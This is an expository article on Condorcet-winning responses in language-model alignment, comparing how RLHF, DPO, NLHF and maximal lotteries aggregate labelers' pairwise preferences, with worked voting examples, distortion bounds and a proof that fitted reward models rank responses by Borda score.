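# Condorcet winners among language-model responses, and which alignment methods return them

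## What a Condorcet winning response is and how to find one

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about elections in eighteenth-century France. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, credits him with noting in 1785 that there may be no such winner with as few as three options.

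Companies train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and people disagree. A training method that turns conflicting judgments into one model is in effect a voting rule. The method is Condorcet consistent if it always produces the answer that beats every other answer by majority, when such an answer exists.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calls such an answer a "Condorcet winning response", because a language model produces responses rather than candidates. Earlier writers used other names, including "outright winner" and "pairwise majority rule winner". *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits both Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) and Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) with bringing Condorcet consistency into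 the study of alignment.

### How a language model learns from comparisons

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model, and a response is one complete output. For a given prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response y and samples from that distribution. The distribution, written π(y | x), is the model's policy. Training on human preferences changes the policy.

The standard way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. In the first, developers collect comparison data. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the better one. Labelers may also rank a longer list, which the developers then split into pairs. The OpenAI work that set the pattern for later systems (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) gave labelers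 four to nine responses per prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs from each ranking.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

The left side is the share of people who prefer y to y'. The right side depends only on the gap between the two scores. The predicted split is even when the scores are equal, 60 to 40 when the gap is about 0.41, and 88 to 12 when the gap is 2. To fit the scores, the developers minimize a sum with one term per comparison, log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))). Each term is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and grows as that gap shrinks or reverses.

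In the last stage the developers adjust the policy to maximize

average reward − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model from which this stage starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when they coincide. The weight τ sets the price of moving. With a large τ the policy stays near the reference model. As τ shrinks toward zero, the best policy puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response, provided that the reference model could produce that response in the first place. Liu and colleagues work in this limit, on the ground that developers keep τ small in practice. The limit is convenient for theory because RLHF then returns one definite response per prompt, and one can check whether it is the right one.

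### The definition

For a given prompt and list of n responses, the pairwise preference P(y ≻ y') is the share of labelers who prefer y to y', so P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1. Response y beats y' when P(y ≻ y') is above 1/2. Liu and colleagues assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of all the responses, without ties or cycles. They often also assume that the group has no ties, meaning that P(y ≻ y') is never exactly 1/2 for two different responses. An odd number of labelers guarantees this, and with an even number a finer comparison can break the tie.

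A Condorcet winning response is a response y* with P(y* ≻ y) > 1/2 for every other response y.

There can be at most one Condorcet winning response. If y and z were both winners, P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) would both exceed 1/2, so their sum would exceed 1, but that sum is always 1.

A Condorcet winner must win a majority in every contest, but the size of the majority doesn't matter. A response that wins every contest by 51 to 49 qualifies, while one that loses a single contest by one vote does not, even if it wins all the others by 99 to 1. Removing other responses from the list can never change the winner, but adding a new one can. This matters more for language models than for elections, since a model can always write another response.

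Researchers apply Condorcet consistency to either the reward model or the trained policy. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, require the reward model to give the Condorcet winner the highest score. Shi and colleagues require the trained policy to produce only the winner. For RLHF, the two requirements coincide as τ goes to zero. At an ordinary value of τ, the reward model can score the winner highest while the policy still samples many other responses.

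### Five labelers and three responses

Liu and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Five labelers rank three responses. Two of them rank y1 first, then y2, then y3. The other three rank y3 first, then y1, then y2. Counting how many labelers prefer the row response to the column response gives this table:

| | over y1 | over y2 | over y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
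| y2 | 0 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 |
| y3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | – |

The Condorcet winning response is y3, which beats each rival 3 to 2. There is also a case for the runner-up, y1, because all five labelers prefer it to y2 and none ranks it last, while two rank y3 last.

### Searching for the winner

The obvious procedure is to hold a majority vote on every pair. That takes n(n − 1)/2 votes, or 45 for ten responses. A knockout followed by a check takes far fewer:

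1. Draw the responses into pairs as in a tennis tournament, hold a vote on each pair, discard the loser, and repeat until one response survives. Each vote discards one response, so this takes n − 1 votes.
2. Put the survivor against every response that it has not yet met. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winning response. If it fails to beat even one, there is no winner.

The knockout never discards a Condorcet winner, because every discarded response has lost a majority vote and a Condorcet winner loses none. Only the survivor can therefore be the winner. But the survivor has been compared with only a few other responses, and one that was eliminated earlier by a different response might beat it. Without the check, the procedure would always return a winner, even when none exists.

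In a balanced draw, the survivor has met at least log₂ n opponents, rounded down, so the search takes at most 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 votes. That is 15 votes for ten responses and 192 for a hundred, compared with 4,950 for the full table of a hundred. No procedure can guarantee a smaller number, according to *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016). Dey credits the result to Balasubramanian and colleagues (1997) and notes that Procaccia rediscovered it in 2008.

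Not every way of picking a best response allows this saving. The Copeland score of a response is the number of other responses that it beats by majority, so a Condorcet winner scores n − 1. Finding the responses with the top Copeland score can require a vote on every pair. Dey's proof uses a table in which all responses have the same number of wins. If a searcher skips one pair, one possible result of the missing vote would drop a response out of the top group.

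In the five-labeler example, the search first compares y1 with y2, and y1 wins 5 to 0. It then compares y1 with y3, and y3 wins 3 to 2. The final check compares y3 with y2, and y3 wins 3 to 2. With only three responses, the search uses every pair, so it saves no comparisons.

These counts assume that every labeler judges every pair, which is expensive. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers usually pay for one labeler per pair, since a second would double the cost. The recorded winner can then differ from the real one. Suppose a developer picks one of the five labelers at random, independently for each pair in the example. The probability that y3 beats both rivals in the recorded votes is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The probability that y1 beats both is 1 × 0.4, or 40 percent. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the three recorded preferences form a cycle. The most likely recorded winner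 is therefore y1, even though the real winner is y3. The remedy is to ask more people about the close pairs.

### Cycles, with and without a winner

A circle can also appear when everyone has voted on everything. This is the case that Condorcet noticed. Take a population in three equal groups:

- one third ranks y1, then y2, then y3;
- one third ranks y2, then y3, then y1;
- one third ranks y3, then y1, then y2.

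Two thirds of the people prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majorities form a cycle because each consists of a different pair of groups. Every response loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

A knockout on these votes shows why the final check is needed. If y1 and y2 are compared first, y1 wins but then loses to y3, so y3 survives. If y2 and y3 are compared first, y2 wins but then loses to y1, so y1 survives. The survivor depends on the order of comparisons, and in both cases the final check shows that it is not a Condorcet winner, because y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1.

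Responses that beat one another by majority in a circle form a Condorcet cycle. It is tempting to equate having a cycle with having no winner, but Liu and colleagues construct a table of four responses that has both a cycle and a winner. The entries are the share who prefer the row response to the column response:

| | over y1 | over y2 | over y3 | over y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
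| y2 | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, so the first three responses form a cycle. But y4 narrowly beats each of them, so it is the Condorcet winner despite the cycle.

The implication does hold in the other direction if there are no ties, so a set of responses with no cycle must have a winner. We can prove this by starting at any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats it, for as long as one exists. Because the list is finite, we either stop at a winner or return to a response we have already visited, which means there is a cycle. The proof needs the no-tie assumption because two responses that split the labelers evenly have neither a winner nor a cycle.

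To find out whether there are any cycles, it is enough to check groups of three responses, because Liu and colleagues prove that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3 in a longer cycle. If y3 beats y1, those three form a cycle. If y1 beats y3, removing y2 leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three. How often a winner exists depends on how labelers' tastes are spread, and in some standard random models winners become rare as the list of responses grows.

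### The Borda score and some related properties

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defined the best option differently, and standard reward modeling is close to his definition. The Borda score of a response is its average share of preferences against the responses it is compared with. With full rankings of n responses, one gets the same order by adding up points, where a first place earns n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and so on down to zero.

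In the five-labeler example, y1 gets all of the votes against y2 and two fifths of the votes against y3, for an average of 0.7. The Condorcet winner, y3, gets three fifths against each rival, for an average of 0.6, and y2 averages 0.2. Borda's method therefore ranks y1 first, and so does a standard reward model trained on these votes.

The two methods can give different winners because they count votes differently. A Condorcet winner needs more than half of the votes in every contest, and any votes beyond that make no difference. The Borda score adds up all the votes, so y1's 5 to 0 victory over y2 makes up for its narrow loss to y3. A Condorcet winner may therefore not have the highest Borda score, but its score is always above the mean. Its share of the votes is above 1/2 in every contest, so its average share is too, while the mean Borda score over all responses is exactly 1/2 when each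 pair counts equally.

Unlike the Condorcet winner, the Borda score depends on how much each pair counts. Halpern and colleagues define the score against a comparison response drawn at random from whatever distribution supplied the data. In the example, y1 has the higher Borda score if y2 makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and y3 does if y2 makes up less. (This calculation counts a response drawn against itself as a tie.) The labelers' preferences are the same either way, so y3 is the Condorcet winner in both cases.

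A Condorcet winner need not have the most first-place votes, although y3 does in the example, where three of the five labelers rank it first. In an election described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters give candidate A 8 first places, B 7, C 6 and D none. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A has the most first places but loses all its head-to-head contests, and B has the highest Borda score, with 44 points to C's 38. Followers of Borda and Condorcet have argued over cases like this since the eighteenth century.

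Xiao and colleagues list Condorcet consistency alongside three other properties that one might want from a rule that turns comparisons into a ranking:

| Property | When it applies | What the rule must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Everyone who compared y with y' preferred y | Rank y above y' |
| Majority consistency | More than half of the labelers rank one response first | Rank that response first |
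| Pairwise majority consistency | A single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair | Return that ranking |
| Condorcet consistency | One response beats every other by majority | Rank that response first |

Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency. If more than half of the labelers rank a response first, those labelers prefer it to each rival, so it is the Condorcet winner. Felsenthal (2010) therefore treats the failure to elect a majority's first choice as a special case of the failure to elect a Condorcet winner. Majority consistency does not imply Condorcet consistency. A rule that counts only first places always elects a candidate who has more than half of them, but in the 21-voter election it elects A instead of the Condorcet winner. The first argument relies on complete rankings. When labelers compare only some pairs, or their answers form a cycle, a "first choice" may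 not exist. Majority consistency then loses its meaning, but the Condorcet winner remains well defined.

Neither pairwise majority consistency nor Condorcet consistency implies the other. Pairwise majority consistency constrains the whole ranking, but only when some ranking agrees with every majority. The top response in that ranking is the Condorcet winner, so a rule with the pairwise property ranks the winner first. When the majorities contain a cycle, as in the four-response table, no such ranking exists, and the rule need not rank the Condorcet winner, y4, first. Condorcet consistency constrains only the first place. In the five-labeler example, a Condorcet-consistent rule could rank y3 first, y2 second and y1 third, although all five labelers prefer y1 to y2. That ranking violates both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality.

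Pareto optimality is a weak requirement on its own, and Xiao and colleagues note that virtually every standard voting rule meets it. The Borda rule meets it too, but fails all the other requirements on the five labelers' votes. It ranks the responses y1, y3, y2. This ranking respects the unanimous preference for y1 over y2, but it places y3 second, even though y3 is a majority's first choice and the Condorcet winner. The only ranking that agrees with every majority is y3, y1, y2.

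## Whether a method should be required to return the winner

A developer who requires Condorcet consistency has to explain why the model in the five-labeler example should answer with y3, which two labelers rank last, rather than y1, which has the higher Borda score. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue for y3 in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They present the same rankings as votes on favorite colors (y1 is red, y2 is green and y3 is blue) and find it counterintuitive that standard RLHF leans toward red when three in five people like blue best.

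### The case for the requirement

The main argument for requiring a method to return the winner is stability. Three of the five labelers would rather have y3 than y1, but no majority would replace y3 with another response. The same holds against policies that mix responses. Suppose one model always returns the winner y* and another samples from some policy π. The probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers the first model's response is the sum of π(y) · P(y* ≻ y) over all responses y, counting y* against itself as 1/2. Every other P in the sum is above 1/2, so the total exceeds 1/2 and the first model wins a head-to-head evaluation on that prompt, unless π also always returns y*.

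But the stability argument depends only on how many labelers prefer one response to another, not on how much the others lose. Two of the five labelers would rather have y1 than y3, and under this argument the only reason to overrule them is that they are outnumbered.

A second attraction is that removing losing candidates doesn't change the Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues start with only red and blue, where blue wins 3 to 2 under any sensible rule. They then add green, which nobody ranks first and which changes nobody's opinion of red and blue, and Borda ranks red first. While the list of candidates in an election is public, the list for a language model is whatever the developers happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues point out that these samples tend to cluster, so that one answer appears in many wordings. If y2 appeared in ten wordings, y1 would beat all ten by 5 to 0,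 and its Borda score would rise from 0.7 to about 0.95. y3 would still score 0.6 and would still be the Condorcet winner.

This protection has gaps. If the candidates include an exact copy of the winner, labelers split evenly between the two, so neither beats the other and, strictly, there is no Condorcet winner. Developers would need to merge duplicates before applying the definition. When no winner exists, removing losing candidates can change the result of any deterministic method that follows the majority when choosing between two responses. For example, suppose such a method returns y1 in the three-group cycle of y1, y2 and y3. If y2 is removed, the method must return y3, because two thirds of the people prefer y3 to y1.

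Maura-Rivero and colleagues also appeal to majority rule: a response that most people rank first should be the output. (Their formal definition requires at least half of the first places, but two responses could each have exactly half, so the threshold has to be more than half.) Few people would dispute this principle for a single vote between equals, but it doesn't fully justify Condorcet consistency. A rule can return the majority favorite whenever there is one and still fail to return other Condorcet winners, as in the 21-voter election.

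Finally, the requirement fits the theory behind reward models. Suppose one set of scores reproduces every pairwise preference through the Bradley-Terry formula. Then P(y ≻ y') is above 1/2 exactly when r(y) is above r(y'), so the highest-reward response is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest Borda score, since a higher r(y) raises y's predicted share against every opponent. Anyone who believes the Bradley-Terry model should therefore accept the requirement, but it adds nothing for them, because the rules disagree only on votes that the model cannot fit, such as those of the five labelers. The highest-reward response also may not be the best one for people on average. With only two responses, every split fits the formula, and a 60 to 40 vote gives the majority's choice the same lead in reward regardless of how much each side stands to gain.

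### Strength of preference

Suppose three people each gain 1 unit of benefit from response A and nothing from B, while two people each gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A's total benefit is 3 units and B's is 20, so a method that returns A delivers 15 percent of the benefit it would have delivered by returning B.

The example is a real objection to majority rule, but it gives no reason to prefer any other method that uses the same data. With two responses, Borda and a count of first places also pick A. The problem comes from asking people only which response they prefer. Halpern and colleagues show that unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the gap in benefit, two populations can produce identical comparison data yet differ in which of two responses does more good.

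Noise in people's answers reveals some of the missing information. The three supporters of A have little at stake, so they may answer carelessly. If the two supporters of B always choose B, and each supporter of A chooses A with probability q, then A's expected share of the votes is 0.6q, which is above one half only when q exceeds 5/6. If A's supporters are less attentive than that, the recorded majority goes to B.

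Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this observation into a theory. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y' with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(y'))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

A large β means that people's choices follow their utilities closely, and a β near zero means that they toss coins. The distortion of a method is the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

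D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

once the number of responses is large, however many people take part. This comes to 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10.

The proof uses an example in which a minority strongly prefers one response, but every pairwise vote is tied. For β = 10, let about 4.8 percent of people have utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else. Let the rest have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority's preference is so weak that it chooses against a only 52.5 percent of the time. Every pair of responses therefore splits 50 to 50, and no method can identify a from the votes. Yet a has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other response. A slight change in the numbers would make one of the worse responses a Condorcet winner.

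How much can a method lose by returning the winner, then? An inequality that Gölz and colleagues prove gives the answer. Write U(y) for the average utility of y, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two responses,

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(y'))

Let y be the Condorcet winner and y' the response with the highest average utility. If they differ, the left side is positive, so U(y)/4 > ℓ · U(y'). The average utility of y' is therefore less than 1/(4ℓ) = D(β) times that of y. So whenever a Condorcet winner exists, returning it loses at most a factor of D(β), and no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

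Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about β for large β, twice the minimum, and at most of order β². With the constraint, it can grow exponentially in β. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, the data mostly compare other responses with a popular response c, which the reference model almost never produces. Responses a and b both tend to lose to c. A tiny minority with intense preferences makes b lose slightly less often than a, so b gets the higher reward, although a gives far more utility on average. Because the constraint keeps the policy too close to the reference model to produce c, training favors b. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy to play a game whose payoff is the pairwise preference, keeps distortion at D(β) in all these settings.

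These guarantees depend on noise in people's answers. As β grows, people answer more reliably, the small signs of indifference disappear and D(β) increases without limit. In the older theory, where voters never err, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues see this as a fault of the older measure, because the best deterministic rule by that standard counts only first places, and few voting theorists recommend it. A developer who worries about intensity would do better to collect more information than to change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per labeler instead of one reveal the whole distribution of labelers' tastes. They also note that response times carry some information about intensity.

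### Compromise and the defense of Borda

Supporters of Borda would have the model answer with y1, because everyone can accept it. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as a measure of broad acceptability, which favors responses that no group strongly opposes. They also report the common objection that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

The defense depends on every position being worth the same amount of utility to everyone. In the five rankings, two labelers place y3 two positions below y1, and three place y1 one position below y3, so under that assumption y1 does more good in total, by 7 points to 6. But the first two labelers place y3 two positions below y1, rather than one, only because y2 is on the list. Removing y2 would not weaken their preference for y1 over y3.

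The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda with an argument about symmetry. Add six labelers to the original five:

- two rank y1, then y3, then y2;
- two rank y3, then y2, then y1;
- two rank y2, then y1, then y3.

Each response comes first twice, second twice and last twice among these six labelers, so they seem to favor none of the responses, and their votes ought to cancel. They do cancel under Borda, since each response gains six points. But adding these labelers changes the Condorcet winner from y3 to y1, which beats y3 by 6 to 5 and y2 by 7 to 4 among all eleven.

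A follower of Condorcet can answer that the six are balanced only over the three responses taken together. Between y1 and y3, four of them prefer y1, and it is hard to see why those votes should not count. The two sides disagree about whether a ranking is one opinion or several separate opinions about pairs, and the mathematics is compatible with either view.

There is more to go on when the labelers are trying to find a correct answer. Condorcet himself thought of voting this way. In his model the options have a true order, and each vote on a pair is right with the same probability p, above 1/2, independently of the others. H. Peyton Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, asked which option is then most likely to be the best, and found that it is the Borda winner when p is close to 1/2. One can check this on the five labelers, who cast 15 pairwise votes in all:

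| If the true order is | Votes that are right |
|---|---|
| y1, y2, y3 | 9 |
| y1, y3, y2 | 10 |
| y3, y1, y2 | 11 |
| y3, y2, y1 | 6 |
| y2, y1, y3 | 4 |
| y2, y3, y1 | 5 |

Let ρ = p/(1 − p). If all six orders are equally likely before the votes, the probability of each order after the votes is proportional to ρ raised to the number of votes that agree with it. The probability that y1 is best is then proportional to ρ⁹ + ρ¹⁰, and the probability that y3 is best is proportional to ρ⁶ + ρ¹¹. y1 is more likely than y3 to be best when p is below about 0.59. At p = 0.55, y1 has a 44 percent chance of being best and y3 has a 40 percent chance. At p = 0.7, the chances are 37 and 62 percent.

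The most probable order ranks y3 first at every p above 1/2. When votes are very noisy, however, two fairly probable orders rank y1 first, while y3 is first in one probable order and one improbable one. The Borda winner is therefore more likely to be the best response when labelers do little better than guess, and in this example the Condorcet winner is more likely to be best when they are reasonably accurate. The model assumes independent errors, but one person's errors tend to be correlated, which matters when labelers share a misconception.

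Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In an example from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a group with 45 percent of the population gets its favorite response chosen under RLHF by falsely ranking the main rival last. NLHF fails the same test of resistance to manipulation for other sets of votes, so this weakness is not unique to Borda.

### Abstaining voters and merged groups

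Condorcet consistency conflicts with two properties that sound harmless. One is participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by voting than by staying away. Suppose a method returns the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise the response with the most Borda points, a rule that the economist Duncan Black proposed. Five labelers rank y3, y1, y2 and four rank y1, y2, y3, so y3 is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 5 to 4. If a tenth labeler ranks y2, y3, y1, then y3 and y2 tie 5 to 5 and there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 13 for y1, 11 for y3 and 6 for y2. The method therefore returns y1, the tenth labeler's last choice, when it would have returned y3 without their vote.

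With three responses, a Condorcet-consistent rule with a better fallback can avoid penalizing voters for taking part. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more responses and at least 25 voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that returns a single response sometimes penalizes a voter for taking part. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) lowers the number of voters to 12 with a computer search, and also presents a Condorcet-consistent rule that never penalizes taking part when there are up to 11 voters.

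Labelers do not usually choose whether to vote, since a company hires them and assigns the comparisons. The practical worry is that a developer might recruit more labelers from a neglected group and end up with a model that the group likes less.

The other property, which Dai and Fleisig (2024) call consistency in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, is that a rule that selects the same option in every part of a divided electorate should select that option for the whole. Young showed in the 1970s that Condorcet-consistent rules cannot have this property in general. Saari's example proves this for three responses. The six balanced labelers have no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule may return any response for them. If it returns y3, it agrees with the result for the original five labelers, but the rule returns y1 for all eleven together. If it returns y1 or y2 for the six,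 we can rename the responses in the five labelers' rankings by moving each name one or two steps around the six labelers' cycle, so that the five have that response as their winner. The same shift would leave the set of six rankings unchanged, so the combined vote again produces a different winner.

Both conflicts arise only when some set of votes has no Condorcet winner. If y is the winner before a labeler who prefers y to z joins, then y already has a majority over z and the new vote adds to it, so z cannot become the winner. A response that beats every rival in two separate groups also beats them in the combined group, because the majorities add up. The paradoxes are therefore objections to how a method behaves when a change in the votes creates or removes a winner, and much weaker objections to returning the winner where one clearly exists.

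Neither theorem applies to a method that may randomize. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery returns it with certainty. A distribution that is unbeaten in each of two groups is also unbeaten when their votes are added together, so merging groups causes no trouble. For participation, let p be the lottery before a labeler joins and q the lottery afterwards. Before the labeler joined, q did not beat p, and afterwards p does not beat q. Only the newcomer's vote has been added, so the newcomer cannot favor p. This means the newcomer prefers a response drawn from q to one drawn from p at least as often as the reverse.

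This guarantee is weaker than the original one. The newcomer could still lose on average if q brings frequent small gains and rare large losses. But language models already sample their responses, so randomizing requires no new capability.

### Minorities and repeated samples

If 60 percent of people prefer response a to response b on some prompt and 40 percent prefer b, a Condorcet-consistent policy always returns a, and the 40 percent never get the answer they want. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies the phrase "tyranny of the majority" to training that treats everyone's preferences as one. The group whose preference wins need not be large. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes a population of nearly equal groups, one slightly larger than the average, in which both RLHF and NLHF assign all the probability to that group's favorite response.

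Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching as an alternative goal, better suited to models that produce distributions. The policy would return a 60 percent of the time and b 40 percent. In general, it would keep the ratio π(y)/π(y') equal to P(y ≻ y')/P(y' ≻ y). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, a policy achieves this ratio for every pair by giving each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Otherwise, matching every pair may be impossible. In the three-group cycle, π(y1) would have to be twice π(y2), π(y2) twice π(y3), and π(y3) twice π(y1), which no probabilities can satisfy. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a separate criterion, group preference matching, to secure fairness between subgroups when the Bradley-Terry model fails. They find that RLHF does not meet this criterion.

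Matching the split in preferences satisfies fewer people overall, even in the simple case. If each person sees one answer, a policy that always returns response *a* gives 60 percent of people the response they prefer. The 60:40 policy does so for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, though members of the minority are better off under it.

The comparison changes when the model offers several answers and the user picks one. The table gives the probability that a random person finds the preferred response among k independent samples:

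| Answers shown (k) | Always return a | Sample a and b 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 96% |

A policy that always returns the same response gains nothing from further samples. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) measures how often a random user likes at least one of a model's k responses as much as a rival's single response. NLHF is optimal for k = 1, where it wins at least half the time against any rival. But when a population splits almost evenly, such as 51 to 49, NLHF cannot guarantee a win rate more than slightly above one half for any k, because it returns the Condorcet winner every time.

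The best guarantee that any method can give in general with k samples is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two samples, three quarters for three, and 90 percent for nine. Cai and Zheng reach it with a game between k + 1 players, each of whom submits one response. A player scores when a random user prefers that player's response to all the others. At a symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same policy, so each player's chance of scoring is at most 1/(k + 1), and no player can raise it by switching to another policy. Hence, if k responses are sampled from the equilibrium policy, the probability that a random user does not prefer a given rival response to all of them is at least k/(k + 1). No method can guarantee more in general, because for every k there are populations in which even a model that chooses its k responses jointly cannot do better, apart from a margin that vanishes as the list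 of responses grows.

To meet the guarantee, the k responses must include every response that is the favorite of more than 1/(k + 1) of the population. With four samples, any group that shares a favorite and makes up more than a fifth of the population will find that favorite among them. The guarantee weakens when the user sees fewer answers than planned. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the guarantee for k samples wins with probability at least ℓ/(k + 1) when it produces only ℓ of them. A policy built for four samples is therefore guaranteed to win at least 80 percent of the time with four but only 20 percent with one, while returning the Condorcet winner guarantees at least 50 percent with one. The case for returning the winner is strongest for a product that shows everyone a single answer.

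A product that knows something about its users can give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes into account the user's groups, which may overlap. Within each group, no fixed distribution of responses is much preferred to what the policy returns. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite that the policy is free to return, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and using separate ratings to measure the benefit. The distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Choosing among four coffees is a fair model of a question of taste, though it is very different from generating open-ended text.

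### Which prompts suit the requirement

The requirement is most plausible for questions of fact, where disagreement is mostly error. A policy that matched a 60:40 split would give the less popular answer 40 percent of the time for no good reason. A majority can also correct individual mistakes. If five labelers judge a pair independently and each is right with probability 0.7, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. But if each is right with probability 0.4, as might happen with a common misconception, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time. On technical questions, developers should therefore choose labelers who know the subject before they consider the voting rule.

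On questions of taste, such as a request for a poem or a name for a cat, the winner is a reasonable default for a single answer to an unknown user, but it is a poor description of what people want. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a target with one winner excludes a good runner-up just as it excludes an unacceptable response. Offering several samples or using some knowledge of the user would serve people better, and both call for a policy that can produce more than one response.

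The requirement is least plausible for prompts about contested moral and political opinions, where being outnumbered is not a sign of being wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals for such prompts: covering the range of reasonable views in the answer (Overton pluralism), adopting a perspective on request, and reproducing the distribution of views in a population. Only the last rules out a fixed answer by definition. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes properties that a system must not violate whatever people prefer, which would also limit what any vote can decide. Condorcet consistency is compatible with such limits if developers first remove the unacceptable responses and then look for a winner among the rest.

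Requiring a method to return the Condorcet winner can even be compatible with balance, depending on which responses are candidates. Suppose 60 of 100 people hold view a, 40 hold view b, and the only candidates are one essay arguing for each view. The essay for a wins. Now add a response c that sets out both views fairly, and suppose everyone prefers it to the essay for the view they oppose. Response c beats the essay for b by at least 60 to 40. The 40 supporters of b also prefer c to the essay for a, so if more than 10 of the 60 supporters of a do too, c beats both essays and is the Condorcet winner.

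## Why standard RLHF and DPO can miss the winner

Given the five labelers' votes, standard RLHF returns y1, although three of the five prefer y3. The cause is the reward model. If no set of scores can reproduce the labelers' preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual fitting procedure fits them only approximately, and the resulting scores rank the responses by Borda score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO), which don't use a separate reward model, also favor y1 for nearly the same reason.

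### A fitted reward model ranks responses by Borda score

The proof is short enough to give in full. Fix a prompt and suppose that the developers have unlimited comparisons. For each one they draw two responses independently from a distribution μ, which gives every response on the list some probability, and ask a random labeler which is better. The reward model is unrestricted, meaning that it can give each response any score. Its average loss is

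L(r) = − Σ μ(y) · μ(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A response drawn against itself counts as a tie.

Now change the score of one response y and hold the others fixed. The comparisons of y with an opponent z add two terms to the loss, one for the labelers who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so with t = r(y) − r(z) the two terms together change at the rate

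−P(y ≻ z) · (1 − σ(t)) + (1 − P(y ≻ z)) · σ(t) = σ(t) − P(y ≻ z)

This is the share of labelers that the reward model predicts for y, minus the share that y really gets. Adding up over all opponents gives

∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · Σ_z μ(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every response. Since μ(y) is positive, we can divide by it and obtain

Σ_z μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z μ(z) · P(y ≻ z)

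The right side is the Borda score of y against opponents drawn from μ. The left side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z μ(z) · σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

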